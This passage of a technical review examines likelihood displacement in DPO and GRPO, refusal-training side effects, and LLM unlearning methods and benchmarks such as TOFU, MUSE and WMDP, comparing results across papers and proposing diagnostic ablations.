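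CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

This score is the bracketed term in the previous formula, with its sign reversed and embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts more displacement. The score is an approximation and needs testing, because its derivation treats the hidden embeddings as free parameters and sets some coefficients to 1, though they can lie anywhere between −2 and 2.

Razin and colleagues ran the test on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They ranked the pairs by score, took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO separately on each subset. On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement, for every model. Subsets with high scores produced severe displacement, while preferred responses gained probability in those with low scores. Two simpler measures of similarity, the number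 of edits that separate the responses and the product of their last hidden embeddings, didn't predict displacement.

The score depends strongly on length. If the two responses have similar embeddings but the rejected one is twice as long, H⁻ is about 2H⁺ and the score is about ‖H⁺‖². If the rejected one is half as long, the score is about −½‖H⁺‖². In pairs with high scores, the rejected response was often the longer one. Razin and colleagues filtered data with a length-normalized score to avoid selecting pairs mainly by length.

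### Refusals that turned into compliance

Razin and colleagues then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses per request. They used a classifier to label refusals as preferred over other responses, and a reward model to rank two responses of the same kind. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal over another.

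DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. The training data contained nothing that rewarded helpfulness, so a tradeoff between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the change.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized scores prevented the fall. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but refusal rates dropped again above that. Adding a supervised term for the preferred responses also prevented the fall, although filtering raised refusal rates further.

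### The predictions of a variance account

If importance-weight variance caused displacement, displacement should disappear when every ratio is 1, because the weights then have no variance. Displacement should also shrink as the number of samples grows.

The one-prompt experiments count against this account. They train on a single pair, so every update uses the whole dataset and has no sampling noise. Adding pairs does not reliably prevent displacement either. Razin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which more training data made displacement worse, and they show mathematically that pairs from other prompts can lower a preferred response's probability. This second piece of evidence is weaker because new pairs introduce new conflicts as well as reducing noise.

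Results from refusal training support the same conclusion. Filtering left 5% of the data or slightly more, which should make any estimate noisier, yet it stopped the preferred answers from losing probability.

### Lazy likelihood displacement in GRPO

Reinforcement learning permits a more direct test because the ratios are available during training. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) had small models write eight solutions to each mathematics problem and kept the problems with both correct and wrong solutions. For each problem, they restored the original parameters, made one GRPO update and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct solutions. Each model was updated on its own solutions, so every ratio was 1, apart from any mismatch between the generation and training software.

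Some correct solutions still became less likely, including a significant portion of those from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and others became only slightly more likely. Deng and colleagues call both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement. The update rewarded the same solutions that became less likely, so the drop was not a failure to generalize to new text.

When the researchers removed the negative examples from the update, the correct solutions gained several times as much probability on many problems. On a few problems they gained less, so negative examples sometimes help. The wrong solutions that did the most harm were often nearly right. On one problem, the model had to count the odd primes below 30. It listed them correctly, then left 29 out of the final set and answered 8 instead of 9. GRPO penalizes every token of such a solution equally, including the correct steps that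 also appear in correct solutions.

GRPO's advantages can add to the problem. If seven of eight solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.38 and the wrong one has −2.65. The wrong one therefore gets seven times the weight of each correct one, even if it is a near miss. These unequal weights come from the rewards, so they would remain even with perfectly on-policy data.

Deng and colleagues extended the embedding analysis to groups of responses and ranked problems by the resulting score. Of the ten highest-scoring problems, 50% were also among the ten with the smallest gains for the DeepSeek model and 60% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, compared with 17.5% and 21.3% expected from a random ranking. Similarity therefore predicts a good part of the displacement here, where importance ratios can predict none of it.

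### Displacement that feeds on itself

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, tracked displacement through whole training runs. Their models answer questions by calling a search engine, reading the results and then continuing the response. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the likelihood of correct responses at first stayed flat while rewards rose. Between about steps 60 and 120, it declined slowly while rewards kept rising and gradients stayed stable. The likelihood then dropped sharply, the gradients grew very large and the run collapsed.

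The single-update test was repeated at different points in training. Between steps 120 and 140, one update made correct responses less likely for more than half of the tested questions.

Two features of search make the problem worse. First, wrong responses often begin with a good search query, and GRPO penalizes that query along with the rest of the response. By step 140, about 60% of wrong responses had a first query that retrieved the same documents as a correct response. Second, the search results are text the model didn't write, and the model assigns lower probability to its own words after them. In the paper's analysis, unlikely wrong responses have a larger influence on the update, so a fall in likelihood makes the next fall larger.

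According to Deng and colleagues, importance ratios become inflated as the spiral accelerates, so variance may contribute to the final collapse. But by then the likelihood had already been declining for dozens of steps. The same failure occurred with GSPO, whose length-normalized ratios normally stay close to 1.

The proposed remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty when an action in a response with a non-negative advantage becomes less likely, and applies it only to the tokens whose probability fell. Without the penalty, a run collapsed at around step 200. A penalty weight of 0.01 delayed the collapse to about step 220, and a weight of 0.2 prevented it. Average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 33.6% to 44.1% with GRPO and from 33.1% to 45.1% with GSPO. The penalty would also slow harmful drift from other sources, so these gains don't prove that displacement started the collapse.

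### The case for sampling noise

Yang (2026), in *ANCORA*, attributes lazy displacement to sampling. ANCORA trains a model to write and solve programming problems that software can formally verify, where valid outputs are rare. Suppose a model has 256 equally likely outputs, of which one is valid. An update that included all of them would push against each invalid output with a weight of 1/256. GRPO samples only eight. If the valid output is among them, the seven sampled invalid outputs each get a weight of 1/8, which is 32 times as large, and the other 248 get none. Yang argues that the model then learns to avoid a few particular outputs instead of invalid outputs in general, and that this lowers the probability of valid outputs that share parameters with those few.

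This distortion is variance, not bias. Each invalid output appears in 7/255 of the groups with one valid output, so its average weight is 7/255 × 1/8, which is 1/255 of the valid output's weight of 7/8, the same proportion as in the full update. Larger groups, or more groups per update, would therefore reduce the distortion. Truncating or normalizing importance ratios would not, because the samples come from the current model, so every ratio is 1 and there is no importance-weight variance.

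The noise is not sufficient by itself either. If each output had its own logit, every such update would raise the valid output's logit by 7/8 and lower seven others by 1/8 each, so the valid output would always gain probability. It can lose probability only if it shares parameters with the sampled invalid outputs, which is the interference Razin and colleagues describe. Sampling noise could determine which outputs interfere in a given step and how strongly. Yang presents the argument as exact calculations plus a plausible mechanism, and does not claim that validity must fall in every domain.

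The single-update tests above rule out unequal importance ratios as the cause, but they all used eight responses per question, so they don't rule out other gradient noise. Repeating the test with groups of 8, 64 and 512 solutions would show how much that noise contributes. If Yang is right, fewer correct solutions should lose probability when the groups are larger, but about as many should if similarity is the main cause.

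### The source of the preference pairs

The source of the pairs also affects displacement, in two opposite ways. Ren argues that DPO should squeeze less when the model itself writes the rejected responses, because the model gives these fairly high probability and squeezing is strongest for unlikely responses. An easier way to get a similar effect is to fine-tune the model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before running DPO. Ren compared a model trained this way with one that had the usual fine-tuning on preferred responses alone. ChatGPT chose the first model's answers 47% of the time before DPO. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT chose them 69% of the time and Claude 60%. Both figures were lower after six epochs.

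In the refusal experiment, by contrast, the models wrote their own preference pairs, and displacement was severe. When Razin and colleagues instead used human-labeled responses from various other models, the preferred responses became more likely and refusal rates didn't fall. If off-policy data simply caused displacement, we would expect the opposite pattern.

The two findings are compatible if improbable rejected responses and similar pairs are separate causes of the lost probability. Text from outside the model tends to be improbable under it, and two samples from the same model tend to be similar. The comparison changed both the content of the pairs and their source, so it can't separate these causes. Either way, the distribution the pairs come from matters because it determines how the update pushes probabilities, even when no weight is large or noisy.

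### The role of negative examples over a whole run

This evidence about mechanisms concerns single updates or the combined effect of both pushes. Wang and colleagues separated the pushes over whole runs using a method called endpoint probing. They took the final model's responses to held-out prompts, returned to earlier checkpoints, and calculated whether each part of the loss was moving the model towards those responses or away from them. The score for each part is the product of two gradients, one of the loss on the final responses and one of that part of the training loss. It closely matched the measured effect of single updates.

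| Method | Push towards positive examples | Push against negative examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NPO | None | Towards the final responses throughout |
| DPO, prompts like the training data | Towards | No clear effect |
| DPO, prompts from another dataset | Towards early, away later | Away early, towards later |
| PPO and GRPO | Towards | Away |

In NPO, the negative examples are the only influence, so they produce the final behaviour. In DPO, they shape the answers to unfamiliar prompts, but only later in training. In PPO and GRPO, they mostly offset the positive examples, so the combined score stays near zero. Wang and colleagues interpret this as keeping the model exploring alternatives, though they note that the scores alone can't show whether it finds better ones.

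A push away from the final responses isn't necessarily harmful. DPO's negative examples had this effect early in training, yet removing them then lowered the model's win rate. Removing the positive examples later also lowered it. Single-step squeezing is therefore a poor predictor of what negative examples do over a whole run. These scores don't measure displacement directly, because the final responses are not the preferred ones. Computing the scores for the preferred responses instead would show how much of any fall in their probability comes from each push.

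### Remedies that change the direction

Capping a pair's weight, lowering the learning rate or enlarging the batch reduces the size or the noise of the updates. For a single pair, none of these changes whether the preferred response's probability initially rises or falls. Across many pairs, unequal weights change the direction of the total update because they determine which pairs' interference has the most effect. Reweighting can therefore reduce displacement if it weakens the pairs that interfere, but there is no particular reason to expect a rule based on importance ratios to pick those pairs. Selecting pairs by CHES score targets the interfering pairs directly.

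Deng and colleagues applied the same idea to tokens in their mathematics experiments. Their method, NTHR, reduces the penalty on the tokens in wrong solutions whose embeddings most resemble those of correct solutions. Setting this penalty to zero raised the probability of correct solutions more than GRPO did on every problem tested. Removing the penalty from the same number of random tokens helped only modestly, so the larger gain must come from which tokens NTHR selects.

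The effect on accuracy was smaller. NTHR raised average scores on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.8 to 2.4 points over GRPO. One of the benchmarks has 30 problems, so a single extra solution on it moves the average by 0.7 points. Removing all negative examples lowered the average by 1.3 points, even though it raised the probability of correct solutions on many problems. Tracking the probability of preferred answers is therefore useful for spotting problems, but raising it does not reliably improve accuracy.

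Other remedies give the two responses in a pair different weights. DPO's equal weights come from a KL penalty, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces that penalty with other measures of divergence, which generally makes the weights unequal. Wang and colleagues propose a controlled version of DPO that gradually moves weight from the preferred response to the rejected one. It improved win rates, although it weakens the support for preferred responses late in training.

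DPO-Shift does the opposite. It multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor f between 0 and 1, so the gradient becomes

−βσ(−m) [ ∇ log π(y⁺) − f ∇ log π(y⁻) ]

where m is the new margin. The preferred response now rises if ‖g⁺‖² is greater than f × g⁺·g⁻. Suppose ‖g⁺‖² is 100, g⁺·g⁻ is 120 and ‖g⁻‖² is 150. The table shows the initial changes in log-probability, up to a common factor.

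| f | Preferred response | Rejected response | Gap between them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (DPO) | −20 | −30 | +10 |
| 0.75 | +10 | +7.5 | +2.5 |
| 0.5 | +40 | +45 | −5 |

At f = 0.75 the preferred response's probability stops falling, but the rejected response's probability rises, and the gap between them grows only a quarter as fast. At f = 0.5 the rejected response gains more than the preferred one, so the update worsens the ranking. Someone who logged only the preferred response would see steady improvement from the top row to the bottom.

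## Checking whether the model loses other abilities

DPO pushes the model towards a preferred response, but gradient ascent and NPO only push it away from the forget set. Neither of these two losses depends on how the model handles any other text, so researchers test the unlearned model separately, both on the forget set and on material it should still know.

### What the benchmarks measure

TOFU has 20 questions and answers about each of its 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10%, called the forget set. The result should match a second model trained without the forget set. Forget quality is the p-value of a test for differences between the two models' outputs, and Zhang and colleagues treat a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. Model utility combines performance on the remaining authors (the retain set), real people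 and general facts. Extraction strength measures how readily the model reproduces the original answers, and should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set.

MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It tests whether the model can continue a forgotten passage word for word, whether it can answer questions about the forgotten text, and whether it can still answer questions about retained text. It also tests whether an outsider could detect that the forgotten text was in the training data. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, and researchers pair it with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) put several benchmarks into one code library and compared eight methods on ten metrics. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) still follows the OpenUnlearning protocol for TOFU.

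Results on WMDP show why forgetting and retention have to be judged together. Yang and colleagues, who developed SatImp, measured these accuracies in percent. Random guessing would score 25% on all three tests. RMU, which is not a likelihood loss, scrambles the model's internal representations of the forget text.

| Method | Biology (lower is better) | Cybersecurity (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
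| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | 64.6 | 39.2 | 58.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| NPO | 52.6 | 46.2 | 56.1 |
| SimNPO | 35.2 | 35.6 | 34.2 |
| WGA | 24.7 | 26.2 | 29.6 |
| RMU | 24.8 | 29.6 | 31.9 |
| SatImp | 24.7 | 24.6 | 32.0 |

Gradient ascent reduced the model to guessing on both the biology questions and MMLU, so the biology score alone would overstate its success. NPO preserved nearly all of the model's general knowledge because it unlearned little. SatImp left the model with only about a fifth of its above-chance MMLU accuracy, although Yang and colleagues call the method's unlearning on WMDP exceptional.

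Even the two TOFU measures of forgetting can conflict. When Yang and colleagues unlearned 5% of the authors from Llama 2, WGA cut extraction strength on the forget set from 0.85 to 0.0002, while NPO cut it only to 0.11. But NPO scored better on forget quality, at 0.05 compared with 0.00000008 for WGA. A retrained model can still guess parts of some answers, so a model that never produces any part of them is easy to tell apart from it. Wang and colleagues, who proposed WGA, distinguish removing the knowledge entirely from removing only the influence of the training data. A team has to decide which it wants before it can say that unlearning went too far.

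### Gradient ascent and NPO on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues ran ten epochs of unlearning on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and averaged the results over five runs. When forgetting 1% of the data, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth update and then deteriorated drastically. When forgetting 5% or 10%, its forget quality peaked below 0.05 before collapsing. Adding a retain term did not prevent this. Stopping at the peak would have limited the damage, but the best stopping point varied between cases with no clear pattern.

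NPO's forget quality instead levelled off after several epochs and stayed there. At 1%, its variants scored nearly perfectly, and at 5% they were the only methods above 0.05. At 10%, only NPO with a retain term achieved meaningful forgetting while preserving utility well. Scoring each method at the epoch with its best forget quality made gradient ascent look better, because this left out its later collapse.

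NPO depended more on the retain term as the forget set grew. With a retain term of equal weight, its forget quality still passed the 0.05 threshold when forgetting 20% and 30% of the data, but was only about 0.001 at 50%. Raising the retain weight to 5 brought forget quality at 50% above 0.05, with model utility above 0.55. A weight of 12 did the same at 90%. The successes at 50% and 90% therefore came from combining NPO with a heavy retain term, since NPO's own weighting was the same in the failed run at 50%.

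The models' answers also show different kinds of capability loss. A model trained using DPO to answer "I don't know" on the forget set, with a retain term, also gave that answer when asked who the first president of the United States was. A model trained using gradient ascent with a retain term correctly answered George Washington, but then produced variations on the word "narrator".

### Later comparisons

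NPO's ranking in later work depends heavily on the set-up. The table combines two comparisons of methods for unlearning 10% of TOFU from Llama 3.1 8B. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenUnlearning scores, which run from 0 to 1. *Learning What to Forget* (Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion, 2026) uses a language model to judge the answers to reworded questions. It reports forgetting as the percentage drop in the worst-case score on the forget set, and damage as the percentage drop on the retain set. GradDiff is gradient ascent with a retain term.

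| Method | Li: forgetting | Li: utility | Yüce: forgetting | Yüce: damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GradDiff | 0.45 | 0.55 | 39.7 | 17.3 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.70 | 48.0 | 5.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.18 | 0.72 | 69.3 | 6.5 |
| WGA | 0.41 | 0.70 | 66.8 | 4.8 |
| RMU | 0.55 | 0.72 | 87.2 | 1.3 |

In the first comparison, NPO forgot the most of these five methods and matched a retrained model's forgetting score of 0.57. In the second, only GradDiff forgot less than NPO, while SimNPO rose from last place to second. GradDiff damaged retained material the most in both comparisons.

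Tuning probably explains part of the disagreement. Yüce and colleagues tuned each method separately and found that several older methods then did much better than earlier papers had reported. But their final scores come from single runs. Reported forget quality varies just as much between papers. For SimNPO, Yang and colleagues measured 0.0001 when forgetting 5% of TOFU, whereas *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) measured at least 0.919 on all three TOFU splits.

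WMDP results for NPO vary in the same way. NPO caused almost no forgetting in the test by Yang and colleagues, but Li and colleagues found that it lowered biology accuracy to 27% and MMLU from 58% to 44%. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) also found that NPO caused too much forgetting on WMDP, and that RMU caused too little. A single score for a method is therefore weak evidence about its weight formula unless the learning rate, the retain term and the stopping point are held constant.

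### Saturation and importance weights

Yang and colleagues varied the weights more systematically. They compared saturation weights, which shrink as a token becomes less likely, with fixed importance weights, which favour tokens that carry an answer's meaning. The table shows extraction strength after unlearning 1% of TOFU.

| Weight | Phi-1.5: retain set | Phi-1.5: forget set | Llama 2: retain set | Llama 2: forget set |
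| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Importance | 0.166 | 0.045 | 0.408 | 0.092 |
| Saturation | 0.128 | 0.006 | 0.386 | 0.057 |
| Product of both | 0.171 | 0.033 | 0.428 | 0.065 |

On both models, importance weights retained more of the other abilities than saturation weights did, but removed less of the targeted knowledge. The paper's text describes the reverse, so its general claim that saturation protects other abilities better is hard to accept from this experiment. Multiplying the two weights together retained the most but removed less than saturation alone.

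Yüce and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, using reference labels for the tokens that carry the information to be forgotten. Their overall score is forgetting minus damage. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent restricted to the labelled tokens scored 39.5. WGA, which shrinks each token's update as its probability falls but ignores the labels, scored 41.5. Applying these shrinking updates only to the labelled tokens scored 86.2. Choosing the right tokens and shrinking the updates thus solve different problems. Saturation weights were worse than chance at identifying the labelled tokens, so WGA's benefit must come from limiting how far each token's probability falls.

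Yang and colleagues also varied the exponent β in the simplified weights p^β and (1 − p)^β, where p is the token's probability. With either weight, raising β improved retention and weakened forgetting. They conclude that weights heavily concentrated on a few tokens leave unlearning incomplete, while nearly uniform weights damage retention.

But β changes the total weight as well as its sharpness. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the weight p^β behaves as follows:

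| β | Weights | Average weight | Effective number of tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.59, 0.03, 0.00001 | 0.21 | 1.1 |

Raising β from 0 to 5 makes the forget term almost five times weaker relative to the retain term. That alone would improve retention and slow forgetting.

Another of their experiments suggests that strength matters by itself. They averaged the saturation weights over each batch and gave every token the batch's average, which removes all sharpness within the batch. Retention still improved as β rose, and forgetting became much weaker. Token-level weights gave a better compromise, so the distribution of the weights matters too. Multiplying each set of weights by a constant, chosen once so that every β starts with the same average weight, would separate the two effects.

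Yang and colleagues also tried keeping some tokens at full weight and dropping the rest. This did better than gradient ascent with a retain term but worse than smooth weights.

### Whether this is a bias-variance curve

The result looks like the tradeoff in the table of truncated ratios, where an intermediate weight gave the smallest error. But that example involved estimating one quantity, and the best weight depended on the number of samples.

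Here the forget set is fixed and complete, and it isn't used to estimate an average under the current model. Uniform weights have no importance-weight variance, yet they do the most damage. Ordinary sampling noise is also an unlikely explanation. In the 1% experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the forget set had 40 answers and each update used a batch of 32, so each gradient covered about four-fifths of the set. Gradient ascent still collapsed after six updates.

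*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* measured model utility on TOFU at 0.628 before unlearning. Across repeated runs, utility fell to 0.459 under gradient ascent (standard deviation 0.014) and to 0.533 under NPO (standard deviation 0.003). If noise were the main problem, the runs would differ much more.

If the retrained model is the target, the error at both ends of the curve is closer to bias than to variance. Nearly uniform weights push the model past the target, and very sharp weights leave it short. An intermediate setting works best because the model ends up between these two extremes. More forget data would not shift the best setting towards exact importance ratios.

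### How the forget gradient affects retained data

Wang and colleagues measured the damage step by step with a quantity they call the G-effect:

G = ∇R · ∇L

Here L is the unlearning loss and R is the ordinary prediction loss on some other data. A small step of size η on L changes R by about −ηG. A negative G on retained data therefore means the update is making the model worse at predicting that data, while on the forget set a negative G is the aim. The approximation holds only for small steps, and the prediction loss does not capture every ability.

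For a weighted loss, G is the sum of each response's weight times ∇R · ∇ log π(y). As with likelihood displacement, a response's weight cannot change the sign of its effect, but it can change how much that response contributes to the total. Suppose two forget responses each contribute −100 on the forget set, but one contributes −80 on retained data and the other −5. With both weights at 1, the totals are −200 on the forget set and −85 on retained data. Cutting the first response's weight to 0.1 changes them to −110 and −13, which is far less damage per unit of forgetting. Halving both weights would leave the ratio of damage to forgetting unchanged.

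Wang and colleagues tracked these effects while unlearning 5% of TOFU from Llama 2. Under gradient ascent, the effect on the forget set reached about −350,000, and the effect on retained data was of similar size. The worst damage came between updates 20 and 40 of about 60. Both effects later returned towards zero, which meant only that the model had stopped getting worse. The early layers changed the most, which Wang and colleagues interpret as damage to general knowledge.

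Both effects were much smaller under NPO. WGA and the token-level version of NPO strongly affected the forget set with comparatively little harm to retained data. But every unlearning loss did some harm, and Wang and colleagues warn that even small negative effects add up over many updates.

Training on replacement answers such as "I don't know" weakened the original answers only at first, and later updates could restore them. Extraction strength on the forget set was 0.77 before unlearning and 0.84 after the full run.

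### Rewordings of the forgotten text

A model can also keep the knowledge while losing the exact words. Li and colleagues asked a model which language a fictitious author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, typically writes in. The original answer was that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the model's probability for that sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.06, and the word overlap between its answer and the original fell from 1.00 to 0.20, but it still answered, "She mainly writes in English." On another question, a model trained with gradient ascent got perfect scores of 0 by repeating the word "always".

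A retrained model might also guess English, so one correct answer proves little, and Li and colleagues compared sets of answers instead. They sampled alternative responses from the original model, grouped them by probability, and had a language model rate how close each was in meaning to the forgotten answer. The most probable alternatives were the closest. Answers from the NPO model were nearly as close, and considerably closer than those from a retrained model.

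This is the squeezing effect that Ren described for DPO. Both gradient ascent and NPO at first made the most probable alternatives more likely. Gradient ascent later destroyed these alternatives and much else, while NPO preserved them. NPO's weight helps explain the difference. It depends only on the probability of the recorded wording, so the updates weaken once that wording is unlikely, even if a paraphrase has become the model's most probable answer.

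Tests on the forget set alone can therefore overstate forgetting. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) generated sentences related to the forget set and found that models had unlearned them less well than the forget set. The mismatch appeared across three models, three datasets, and both NPO and RMU. Yüce and colleagues compared two methods with almost equal extraction-strength scores (0.712 and 0.717). When a judge scored answers to reworded questions, one had an overall score of 35.4 and the other 78.1.

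Li and colleagues' remedy adds the model's own likely outputs to the forget set. One version lowers the probability of the most likely tokens at each position as well as the recorded token. The second version also unlearns whole responses sampled from the model, either once before training or repeatedly as the model changes. On WMDP, the second version kept MMLU at 54%, compared with 44% for NPO, and forgot slightly more. On TOFU, its lead in the combined score was larger when forgetting 5% (0.60 against 0.53) than 10% (0.64 against 0.63). Reweighting the recorded answer could not have this effect, because the paraphrases were never in the loss.

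### Retain losses

A retain loss trains the model to predict chosen text well, and its effect gets stronger as those predictions get worse. Reweighting the forget set can slow the damage, but it doesn't train the model to reverse it.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on 10% of TOFU, raising the retain weight from 0 to 5 steadily improved utility. Forget quality also improved up to a weight of 2, then declined. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the resulting model resembles a retrained one. Too large a retain weight may then weaken the forgetting.

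The form of the retain loss matters too. Wang and colleagues compared ordinary prediction loss on retained text with a KL penalty that keeps the model's predictions on that text close to the original ones. Both helped, but the KL penalty protected the model more. A third option, which preserves internal representations, was unstable.

A retain loss protects mainly what its data cover. Shi and Wang found that agents unlearned with NPO failed on a kind of household task missing from the retain set. A retain loss also cannot always offset a forget loss that pushes with constant strength. In tests by Yang and colleagues, gradient ascent on 5% of TOFU with a retain term still reduced Llama 2's extraction strength on retained data from 0.85 to 0.21, while NPO left it at 0.58.

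### Smoothed gradient ascent

Where suitable retain data are hard to find, a team can generate harmless responses to accompany each forget response. Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, do this by adapting label smoothing, which spreads a training target over several labels. With K − 1 harmless responses and a smoothing rate r, the target coefficients are

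forget response: −(1 − r(K − 1)/K)

each harmless response: −r/K

The model unlearns responses with negative coefficients and learns those with positive ones. With three harmless responses and r = −0.4, the forget response has a coefficient of −1.3 and each harmless response has +0.1. This pushes against the forget text more strongly than gradient ascent does, so any gain in stability has to come from the added harmless responses.

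That gain was real but uneven. The table shows results for unlearning a Harry Potter book, with each model at the smoothing rate that gave it the lowest perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and accuracy is the average over nine standard tests.

| Model | Measure | Before | Gradient ascent | Smoothed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-2.7B | Perplexity | 15.6 | 10⁷¹ | 670,000 |
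| OPT-2.7B | Accuracy | 47.6% | 36.7% | 45.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | Perplexity | 9.0 | 47.3 | 11.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Accuracy | 56.2% | 50.9% | 56.8% |

On OPT, the smoothed model recovered most of its accuracy but still could not predict ordinary text. On MUSE News, its score for retained knowledge was 1.9, compared with 55.2 before unlearning and 0 for gradient ascent. Pang and colleagues count this as a pass because they require only a score above 0. The coefficient on the forget response never shrinks, so smoothing changes the update's direction but doesn't limit how far it goes.

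### Stopping at a margin

Fading weights slow the fall in probability but do not determine when training should stop. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* introduces MASC, which compares the probability of each token in a forget response with those of the model's few most likely alternatives at that position. If the original token has a probability of 0.4 and two alternatives have 0.3 and 0.1, its share among the three is 0.5. Once this share is safely below a chosen limit, the token contributes no forget gradient. A KL penalty limits changes to the model's predictions on the retain set. Training ends when few enough tokens exceed the limit in a sample of 8 to 16 forget responses, so there is no need to evaluate a series of saved models afterwards.

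The limit also bounds the chance of exact repetition. If at least 90% of the tokens in a 60-token answer each have a probability of at most 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is at most 0.5⁵⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷. This bound applies when tokens are sampled at random. A model that always picks the most likely token could still repeat the answer if each original token had a probability of 0.4 and two alternatives had 0.3 each.

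After unlearning 10% of TOFU, MASC had a model utility of 0.67, compared with 0.60 for SimNPO and 0.63 for the original model. It finished in 88 seconds, while SimNPO took 542 and NPO took 856. On MUSE Books, MASC's retained-knowledge score fell only from 69.1 to 65.3, and its score for knowledge of the forgotten books was 30.9, close to a retrained model's 30.3. On MUSE News, its retained-knowledge score fell from 54.9 to 23.1, and it forgot more than a retrained model. NPO with a KL penalty kept a retained-knowledge score of 44.4 on MUSE News but forgot much less.

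Besides having a stopping rule, MASC differs from the other methods by training small added matrices and leaving the original parameters frozen. The rule also cannot simply be attached to another loss, because the share of tokens above the limit hardly changed under SimNPO or GradDiff after the same amount of training.

Yüce and colleagues build a stopping point into the loss by using p^β log p, which has its minimum at p = e^(−1/β). With β = 0.5, the loss lowers a token's probability until it reaches 0.14 and would raise it again below that. This requires differentiating through p^β, which would be a coding error in WGA because WGA treats p^β as a constant.

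Neither stopping point covers paraphrases, and MASC may encourage them. Its forget gradient makes the likely alternatives to each original token more probable, while the token-level method of Li and colleagues makes them less probable. MASC did improve scores on reworded questions, but its bound applies only to the original wording. Raising the probability of those alternatives helps unlearning if they lead to a different answer, but harms it if they lead to the same answer in other words.

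## Telling a variance problem from other causes of collapse

A run can fail for several reasons that produce similar symptoms. Unequal weights can make the gradient noisy. The loss can keep lowering the probability of negative examples without limit. The data can lack the responses that matter. An update on one response can also lower the probability of a similar response that should become more likely. Six changes help separate these causes, each made on its own from a checkpoint saved before the failure. The table shows the results expected from each cause, although a real run can have more than one.

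| Change | Variance | Unbounded objective | Missing coverage | Interference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger batch | Failure comes later or not at all | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Exact gradient on a small problem | Failure disappears | Failure remains | Failure remains unless the sum includes the missing responses | Failure remains |
| All ratios set to 1 | Training becomes steadier | Worse, if small ratios were holding back the push | Little change | Little change |
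| Limit on one tail | A cap on large ratios helps | A floor under the ratios of negative examples makes it worse | Little change | Little change, unless the limit happens to hit the interfering responses |
| Lower learning rate | Less damage for the same progress | Same damage, later | Same wrong answer, later | Same damage, later |
| Fresh samples | Helps, because ratios return to about 1 | Helps, because suppressed responses stop appearing | Helps where the other changes did not | Failure can remain |

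### Removing the noise

When testing a larger batch, the learning rate and the number of updates have to stay the same, because raising the learning rate along with the batch size would hide the effect. With a fixed dataset, the largest batch is the whole dataset, which leaves no sampling noise in the gradient of that dataset's loss. If the run still fails at that size, sampling noise was not the cause. If it recovers, the importance ratios are only one possible cause, because a larger batch reduces every kind of noise.

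On a toy problem with few possible responses, a program can compute the exact gradient instead of estimating it from samples. Summing over the recorded data removes sampling noise but leaves gaps in coverage, while summing over every possible response removes both. The toy model needs parameters shared by several responses to reproduce interference between them.

### The GRPO ablation

In GRPO, the importance ratio both corrects each token's gradient and triggers clipping. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed these functions separately in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Each batch held eight responses to each of 128 prompts. In the basic setting, they split the batch in half and made one update on each half.

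| Run | Updates per batch | Ratio multiplies the gradient | Clipping | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 2 | Yes | Yes | Stable |
| No correction | 2 | No | Yes | Stable, slightly worse |
| No clipping | 2 | Yes | No | Unstable |
| Neither | 2 | No | No | Unstable |
| Fully on-policy GRPO | 1 | Always 1 | Never takes effect | Improves, then collapses |

Two other GRPO-style methods, DAPO and GSPO, also stayed stable without the correction. The last two rows of the table are the most useful for diagnosis because both runs failed even though every importance weight was 1, so the weights had no variance. The fully on-policy run also computed each gradient from twice as many responses, which should have reduced other noise.

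The result for the correction is narrower, and Zhang, Kim and colleagues limit their claim to training with few updates per batch. With two updates per batch, the first half of the batch is on-policy and the second half is only one update old, so the ratios are already close to 1 and setting them to exactly 1 changes little.

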